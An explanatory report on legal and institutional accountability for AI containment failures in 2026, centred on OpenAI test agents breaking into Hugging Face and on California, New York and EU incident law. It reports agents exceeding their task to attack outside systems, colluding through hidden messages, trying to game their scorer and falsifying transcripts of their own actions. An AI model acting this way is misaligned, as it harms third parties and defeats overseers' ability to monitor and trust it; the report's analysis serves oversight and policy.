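# Accountability for containment failures at AI developers: who answers, and with what consequences

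## What is a lapse in containment, and what does it mean to answer for one?

In AI development, containment means the technical and organisational barriers a company uses to keep an AI system from affecting the outside world while the system is being tested or used internally. The usual technical barrier is a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with little or no connection to the internet. The organisational barriers include the people who watch the logs and the rules on who may stop a run and what counts as an emergency. A lapse in containment is a failure of these barriers, whether or not anyone is harmed.

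Lapses in containment became a practical problem in 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable models, entered the computer systems of outsiders who had not consented. AI agents are language models that act over many steps by running commands and using software tools. Accountability for such a lapse is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and attach consequences. A sanction is a consequence someone faces because of the failure, such as a fine, a court order or a dismissal.

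### Why developers test models with safeguards removed

Developers train publicly released models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate programs, called classifiers, to screen inputs and outputs. These protections interfere with capability tests, because a developer learns little about whether a model could break into a bank if the model refuses to try. OpenAI (2026) gave this reason in its first public notice of the July incident, saying it had switched off the production classifiers to estimate the most its models could do. Developers then use the test results to decide which safeguards a release needs.

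Anthropic tests in the same way, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the practice is safe as long as the containment holds. With the other layers of protection off, safety depends almost entirely on the sandbox.

Sandboxes also have openings by design. An agent that writes software needs to install packages, and some tasks require access to web pages. In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI described its controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. It also claimed that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the July activity as unsafe. If that is right, the tests most likely to lead to a break-in had the fewest safeguards against one.

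### The lapse, the harm and the handling

In public debate, people tend to confuse the lapse, the harm and the handling. The lapse is the failure of the barrier, the harm is what other people suffer from it, and the handling is what the developer does next: noticing the lapse, stopping the activity, telling those affected and repairing the damage.

The harm a lapse causes, the care a company took beforehand and its handling of the lapse afterward can vary independently. In July 2026, agents planted altered software in a store from which OpenAI's own test machines could have drawn it. OpenAI found no sign that any other machine ever ran it. That was a near miss, a lapse that could have caused serious harm and did not. OpenAI would have been no more or less careful beforehand if another machine had run the software, so a system based only on harm will treat two equally careless companies differently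 according to their luck. A company may also suffer a lapse that even a careful company would not have prevented, and then withhold the news for months. Poor handling of one lapse can also allow the next to happen, which is roughly the charge against OpenAI.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In early July OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

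Around 26 May, agents in training runs reached the internet through an internal software service, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, after the same internal service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaw and reported it to the vendor on 6 July. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

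On 8 July agents reached the public internet again, through a separate, previously unknown flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, partly with login credentials that users had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 server processes, and within 13 hours of the first one they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories, production credentials and private data related to the tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports Hugging Face's later finding that the customer content they reached consisted of five datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmark.

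Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, closed the holes, reported the matter to law enforcement and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but did not know whose it was. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's responders to investigate their own agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, contacted Hugging Face, and learned that two of the credentials matched ones it had already replaced. OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement to Hugging Face that day and to the public on 21 July.

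In that public notice, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Its technical report supports a weaker claim. Separate activity on OpenAI's infrastructure triggered the alert of 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended, and the two companies found the connection when they compared their information.

### What the outside investigators found

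METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their joint account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which should have worked alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

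Many of these agents had been given tasks that were impossible by accident, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had said in July that the models went after the test solutions. Agents also joined the attack after writing in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task.

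In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions. The falsification was small in scale, but transcripts are the main evidence after such an event, and an inquiry that takes them at face value could reach the wrong conclusions.

The investigation had narrow limits, which METR disclosed. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the dates to be examined, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were out of scope. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, though METR states that it noted in the text any removal important to its conclusions. METR accepted no fee, but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some judgement calls in the drafting. The investigation therefore provides good evidence about what the agents did, but almost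 none about who at OpenAI should have stopped the tests, and when. METR has argued for fuller inquiries. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take months.

### Other cases in 2026

When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, a company spokesperson responded that every major AI lab had identified the same problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Anthropic's disclosures support this claim for at least one competitor. Anthropic described three incidents on 30 July. It added a fourth and revised part of its first account in a later alignment assessment, a study of whether its models had behaved as intended.

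| Developer and model | Date of break-in (2026) | System reached | Who found it | Days until the affected party heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 11–13 July | Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face | 9 from the start of the break-in; Hugging Face knew of the intrusion but not its source |
| Anthropic: early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Third parties' systems | Anthropic, in August | More than 180 |
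| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | April to July | A company's infrastructure and user data | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Notice sent 3 days after discovery |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 | April to July | 15 systems that installed harmful software; a security company's database | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Notice sent 3 days after discovery |
| Anthropic: internal research model | April to July | A company's internet-facing application | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Notice sent 3 days after discovery |

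The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in April, so about three months passed between break-in and notice in at least one case. One of the three organisations had not answered by 30 July. Anthropic has since notified everyone affected.

All four Anthropic incidents took place in test environments built by one outside contractor, identified in Anthropic's July account as Irregular. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Anthropic began checking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and the two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Congressman Greg Casar's office wrote in a follow-up letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's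 first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the January case. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no further case of similar severity.

In the cases with known dates, the organisations gave notice within days of discovering the lapse, and most of the delay came before discovery. A legal duty to report lapses promptly after discovery would therefore have changed little for the organisations in the table, unless it also required them to look for lapses.

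One further case is borderline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so the model broke the expectation that it would keep to its task without breaching a sandbox. Whether that expectation counts as containment depends on how much a tester may rely on a model's good behaviour as a barrier.

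The number of lapses is in dispute. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but had reported more than 80 to investigators. The complaint mentions Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation among the places involved. No court has tested these allegations, and an incident is not necessarily a successful attack.

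### Degrees of fault

Legal systems distinguish degrees of fault, which a hypothetical case can illustrate. Suppose an AI agent gets out of a company's test environment and copies a stranger's files.

- Blameless error: the company had taken every precaution a careful developer would take, and a flaw that nobody knew about defeated them.
- Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take. An engineer sees an alert that ought to prompt a check, and lets the run continue.
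- Recklessness is going ahead despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk. Managers know that agents got out last week and could reach strangers' systems, and they restart the same test unchanged to meet a deadline.
- Intent: somebody at the company points the agent at the stranger's files on purpose.

Strict liability, by contrast, is a duty to pay for harm even when the defendant took reasonable care. The textbook example is a demolition firm that uses explosives and must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall no matter how carefully it laid the charges.

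Intent seems to be ruled out in the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The case for blameless error is that the agents got out on 8 July through a new flaw, just after OpenAI had blocked the earlier one.

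The case for negligence rests on the two weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized OpenAI's technical report as describing several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But by 5 July its responders knew that agents had seized control of an internal service, and the tests restarted two days later. A reasonable developer might have asked whether agents that had found one way through would find another. No court has ruled on this argument, which looks like the strongest one against the company and concerns its handling of the earlier lapse more than the escape itself.

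Recklessness would require knowledge. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July that agents were communicating, or what that meant. But one internal team had seen such messages, and some forbidden internet access, around 26 May, and responders had seen the messages again on 27 June. Whether OpenAI was reckless may therefore depend in large part on whether a company "knows" what its employees know only in pieces, and courts have disagreed on this.

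Anthropic stressed in July that its models, unlike OpenAI's, had got out through an open path and had not exploited a new flaw. This is reassuring about the models but not about the company, since an open connection is much easier to check for than an unknown flaw. Anthropic itself listed measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time.

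Anthropic's later assessment also uses the word "recklessness", but to describe its models' behaviour. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, because the models said they believed they were in a simulation. After a closer study, it withdrew part of that. It now thinks the models read the evidence in a biased way and showed recklessness, which it defines as a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Claude Mythos 5, the worst case, kept taking offensive actions in re-runs that made it clearer the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. These findings don't establish that anyone at Anthropic was reckless in the legal sense, though they may matter for what the company ought to foresee next time.

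### Who may answer, and with what consequences

The company is the most obvious party to answer, since it owns the model, runs the test and has the money. Its board may answer for oversight, which at OpenAI is the task of a Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An executive may answer for the decision to test at all or to resume testing, and an engineer for a single judgement, such as the advice on 27 June to let the run go on. A testing contractor may answer for the environment it built. Anthropic chose to treat the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", citing the engineering practice of the blameless postmortem, in which reviewers look for causes without assigning blame. That settles who makes the fixes, but not how Anthropic and Irregular would divide any damages.

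The consequences come in six kinds, and one event can bring several of them.

- Explanation: an account to a regulator, a court, a legislature or the public, whether the company volunteers it or someone demands it, as Casar's office did.
- Repair, which covers closing the hole and helping the victim recover. OpenAI rebuilt its test systems and gave Hugging Face's defenders access to models with fewer cyber restrictions.
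- Compensation, meaning money for those who suffered the loss.
- A fine, which goes to the state and need not match anyone's loss.
- Restriction: a limit on what the developer may do, such as a court order or a suspended permission. The pauses that developers imposed on themselves in 2026 had a similar effect without the compulsion.
- Prosecution, with a criminal conviction as the possible result. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under the main US computer-crime statute.

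The list of those who may answer leaves out the model, because legal sanctions attach to persons, meaning human beings and the organisations that the law treats as persons, such as companies. OpenAI stopped all training and use of its research model by 25 July, encrypted it and locked it away. These steps resemble punishment, but in law they were a company's decisions about its own software. Unlike a company, a model owns nothing that a court could take and has no standing to defend itself. It would also be hard to say which offender to punish, because the 700 agents in the attack were copies of two models running side by side, and each stopped existing as a separate agent when its run ended.

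Penalizing the model would not serve the purpose of a penalty either. Fines deter because managers and shareholders would rather keep the money. Retraining may well change how a model behaves, but that is repair, and if the model is deleted, only its owner bears the loss. The closest thing to an exception is in maritime law. In many countries a claimant can sue a ship, and the court can seize and sell it, but the loss still falls on the ship's owner.

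## What do the laws written for frontier AI require and punish after an incident?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law aimed at developers of the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It punishes companies for failing to report certain incidents, making misleading statements about risk, and breaking their own published safety policies, but not for a containment failure itself.

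### Who must report under SB 53, to whom and how fast

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) sorts companies into two tiers. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

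Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a victim like Hugging Face could have filed its own report. But the Act does not require the developer to tell the victim anything.

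The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, and from January 2027 it must produce a yearly summary with identifying details removed. The Office cannot impose fines, and only the attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.

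The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company with a frontier model has the same duty to report, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so. For the smallest company the clause covers, the $1 million cap is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act does not explain how to count violations, which could matter more than the cap in a case with many incidents.

### The Hugging Face incident against the four definitions

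SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares each with the events of July 2026 and with an earlier draft of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative staff analysis for a July 2025 hearing, describes that draft. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Kind of incident in the final law | Hugging Face incident | July 2025 draft |
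|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or bodily injury | Not met: no reported injury | No injury needed |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Not met on the natural reading: nothing near the required scale | Similar, with a threshold of 100 people instead of 50 |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury | Damage to money or property also counted |
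| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | No need to show increased catastrophic risk |

The second kind depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the control of its developer or user. The agents' conduct in July fits two of these descriptions very well, but the damage was far below the thresholds. Because the definition covers a risk of mass casualties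 or enormous losses, it is hard to see how that risk could materialise without them. A lawyer could still try to argue that it "materialised" as soon as the agents attacked, and that any resulting harm is enough.

The result on the third kind probably depended on a few words deleted after the July 2025 draft. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, and Hugging Face had to close security holes and replace credentials, which costs money. Under that draft, this might well have been enough to qualify.

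The fourth kind is the only one that requires no actual harm. Its first condition is met if the agents that falsified records of their own actions did so to get around OpenAI's monitoring. The exception for tests covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior," which here means deception of the developer, whereas ExploitGym is designed to test hacking skill. An incident is therefore not exempt just because it began in a test.

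The last condition is that the deception happened "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". One could argue that it did, because agents able to break into Hugging Face might have done serious harm to a hospital network. One could also argue that it did not, because the agents were looking for information about a test and reached little customer data. Reasonable people could disagree, and the developer, which decides first, has an obvious reason to conclude that no report is due.

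California's officials agreed with OpenAI. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The article does not give his reasoning for each clause, but the limits that mattered seem to have been the words "death or bodily injury" in two of the definitions and the requirement of catastrophic risk in the other two.

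Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation came out, so he may not have known about the falsified records. SB 53 lets a developer amend a report it has filed, but the law has no procedure for revisiting a decision that no report was due.

### The dispute over the threshold

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had wanted a stronger law. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, writing that regulation needed to rest on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. Wiener now says that the veto was a mistake and that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, according to Mission Local. He is probably right, because SB 1047 would have required a report when an event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even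 if no one had been hurt. The events it listed included a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group whose sister organisation sponsored SB 53, put more weight on prevention. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and a duty to take measures against incidents like this one. His claim is harder to judge, because an auditor who checked OpenAI in the spring would have had to find a flaw that OpenAI did not know about. An auditor could more easily have asked what the company planned to do if agents got out once.

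Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they responded to opponents' concerns by limiting certain categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, linked the weaker text to lobbying by the tech industry.

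The argument for a narrow threshold is that a state office cannot usefully read about every security problem at every AI company. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Newsom's spokesperson added that the law was designed to be updated as threats changed. The argument has some merit. It is a lapse in containment when an agent opens a web page it was told not to open, but an office that received thousands of such reports might miss a serious one.

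But legislators could have excluded trivial events and still covered the July attack, for instance by requiring a report whenever a model enters an outsider's systems without permission. Mission Local notes that SB 53 also did not cover the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

The narrow threshold also fits poorly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks while policymakers are still unsure what to require. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and is meant to let public bodies verify the results. In its first serious test, the reporting duty generated no evidence. The public learned what happened from OpenAI, Hugging Face and investigators OpenAI had given access. *Trust but Verify*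 concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it lists how incident reports are sorted among the choices that will shape the law for years. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

### How a company's own policy becomes law

A lapse too small to report can still violate SB 53 if it breaches the developer's own safety framework. Each large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for measuring and controlling catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company responds to critical safety incidents and manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The penalty for failing to follow the framework has the same $1 million cap.

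The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. OpenAI's summaries from the first half of 2026 could show what the company thought its internal agents might do and whether it had considered that they could escape.

The company mostly decides what goes into its framework, which gives it a reason to write vague promises, since they are harder to break than precise ones. It can also loosen a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Still, SB 53 matters because it makes voluntary policies binding. Before it, a developer that ignored its own safety policy mostly risked embarrassment.

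SB 53 is weakest on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect employees who report violations, if they are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

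### The Midas Project's complaint about Astra

The most detailed public allegation that a developer broke its framework came from a watchdog, which fits that prediction. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, claims that OpenAI violated SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The allegation is separate from the Hugging Face incident and concerns missing paperwork about loss of control.

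Forlini (2026) sets out the claim in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the law. In it, the company said it would assess each new model in four categories (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign a risk tier from one to three in each. The tier determines the safeguards. But the published safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in September contain no risk tiers.

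OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's cyber capabilities "critical", the highest level. OpenAI says that policy remains the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices correspond to particular legal requirements. The Midas Project replies that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control.

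According to Forlini, the newer document commits OpenAI to a specific assessment of each model, which makes the company's answer weaker than if the document only described the older one. SB 53 also requires a large developer releasing a new model to publish a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, including the results. So even if OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it may have had to publish something about them. The company has a better argument on harmful manipulation, which need not involve catastrophic risk as the law defines it. No court or regulator has ruled on any of this.

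The penalties would be small. OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if a court counted one violation for each release, or $12 million if it counted one for each missing category. Fortune (2026) had already reported a watchdog's accusation in February over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied that accusation too.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, to stop models from getting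 around a company's internal controls (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

This proposal would help, because the word "could" covers near misses and the attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify. But it is slightly wrong about where the gap in the law is. SB 53's reporting duty already applies to models in training, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a frontier model, and the Office's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. The July attack went unreported because nobody died and no catastrophe followed.

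OpenAI's proposed definition also covers only harm to outsiders. The agents' seizure of OpenAI's internal service, discovered on 5 July, involved no third party, so under that definition the company might still not have disclosed it, even though it was the warning most worth passing to someone outside. The quoted request is also for monitoring, which would give the state no new information without a duty to report the findings.

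### New York, Illinois and the threat of federal pre-emption

New York and Illinois followed California with their own laws. New York's main addition is faster incident reporting. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as building on SB 53, and Illinois' SB 315 as the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors.

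| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Top penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
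| Outside audit | None; legislators dropped it | None |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

A shorter deadline could make a practical difference. If the seizure of OpenAI's internal service on 5 July had been a reportable incident, California's deadline would have allowed a report as late as 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required one by 8 July, three days before the attack began. An official would still have needed the expertise and power to act on the report in those three days. Because New York's definitions are so close to California's, the seizure would most likely not have triggered a report in either state.

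Under Illinois' audit rule, an auditor can look for problems that the company has not noticed or does not want to report. This matters because most of the delay in the 2026 cases came before the companies discovered anything. How much the rule helps will depend on whether auditors examine the test environments directly or mainly read the company's documents about them.

Federal law could displace all three statutes. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 sought a uniform national AI policy and discouraged state regulation. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that existing federal law overrides the state's. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, as Mission Local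 noted, and federal action has not yet removed any of these duties.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. If Congress adopted SB 53's definitions and barred states from going beyond them, every state would have the gap that the July attack exposed.

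### The European Union's broader trigger

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents are those that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

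"Without undue delay" is vague, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, turns it into deadlines. A company that signs the Code promises a first report within a number of days after it learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of model weights
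- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

The five-day category describes the Hugging Face incident far better than anything in SB 53, because it requires neither an injury nor a billion-dollar loss. OpenAI identified its agents' role on 20 July, so if the Code applied, a first report was due by 25 July. Whether it applied depends on the status of the models.

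The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. OpenAI's internal research model, which it never released, seems to fall squarely within that exception. The reporting duty may well apply to GPT-5.6 Sol because it was a commercial model, but OpenAI could argue that a version running with its safeguards off in an internal test was not the product it had put on the market. OpenAI could therefore have to report on one model and not the other, even when both are involved in the same attack.

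The duty could reasonably be read more broadly. Signatories to the Code commit to managing systemic risks over a model's whole life, including its development, and under the Commission's guidelines that life begins with the main training run. They may therefore have promised more than the Act strictly requires. But the Code is a way of showing compliance with the Act and has no fines of its own, so the Commission would have trouble punishing a company for an incident that the Act doesn't cover. European law is therefore least clear about the model most likely to escape during testing.

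The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall a model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

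The July attack happened about three weeks before those powers began. The reporting duty had applied since August 2025, so a company that still had not reported a covered incident after 2 August would be more exposed than one that reported late but did so in July.

### Enforcement so far

No developer is publicly known to have paid a penalty for an incident under any of these laws. When California acted against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, it used older, more general laws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance.

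SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which seems to fit the complaint's allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. But the law excuses statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and the state would have to show that OpenAI's statements concerned catastrophic risk, not just safety in general. SB 53's enforcement clause also provides only for a civil penalty. It does not mention court orders that would change how a company tests its models, which are a central part of what Bonta is asking for. The Act leaves other legal duties and remedies intact, so he was free to seek such orders under other laws.

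## Can general civil law make a developer pay or change its conduct?

General civil law applies to AI developers as it does to any other business. A court considers whether the company misled people, endangered the public or failed to take care. It does not need to decide whether an event was a critical safety incident. Under this law, a state can seek penalties and court orders, and the victim of a break-in can seek compensation.

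### What California alleges

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two defendants, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, and allows the state to name up to 100 more later. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge. No court has ruled on any of them. A week after the state sued, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentioned no ruling or further filing.

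The state's main allegation is that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but it was breaking its own internal policies. The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

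The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. In a public statement quoted by CBS News, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without a list of the incidents, outsiders cannot tell how many resembled the July attack and how many were trivial.

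The state says OpenAI refused to provide that list. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. If the case gets past OpenAI's first objections, the state can demand internal records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and ask the judge to enforce the demand. The suit could therefore produce the information that SB 53's reporting duty did not.

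The complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI's technical report credits its own responders with the discovery. Either way, the company did not make the connection until a week after the attack ended, which weakens its claim of constant oversight.

### The unfair-competition claim

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. To prove that a practice was fraudulent, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive reasonable members of their audience. It does not have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on the statements and lost money. The standard of proof is the ordinary civil one, more likely than not.

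To show an "unlawful" practice, the state would have to prove that OpenAI broke some other law. IBTimes UK reports an allegation that the company allowed agents to enter outsiders' systems without permission. Computer-crime laws might apply, but they generally require intent. "Unfair" is the vaguest of the three terms. Courts have used several tests for it, including one that weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness.

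The deception theory looks like the strongest part of the case, because much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. NPR reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If OpenAI was promising constant oversight at the time, the state can cite that admission as evidence that the promise was false.

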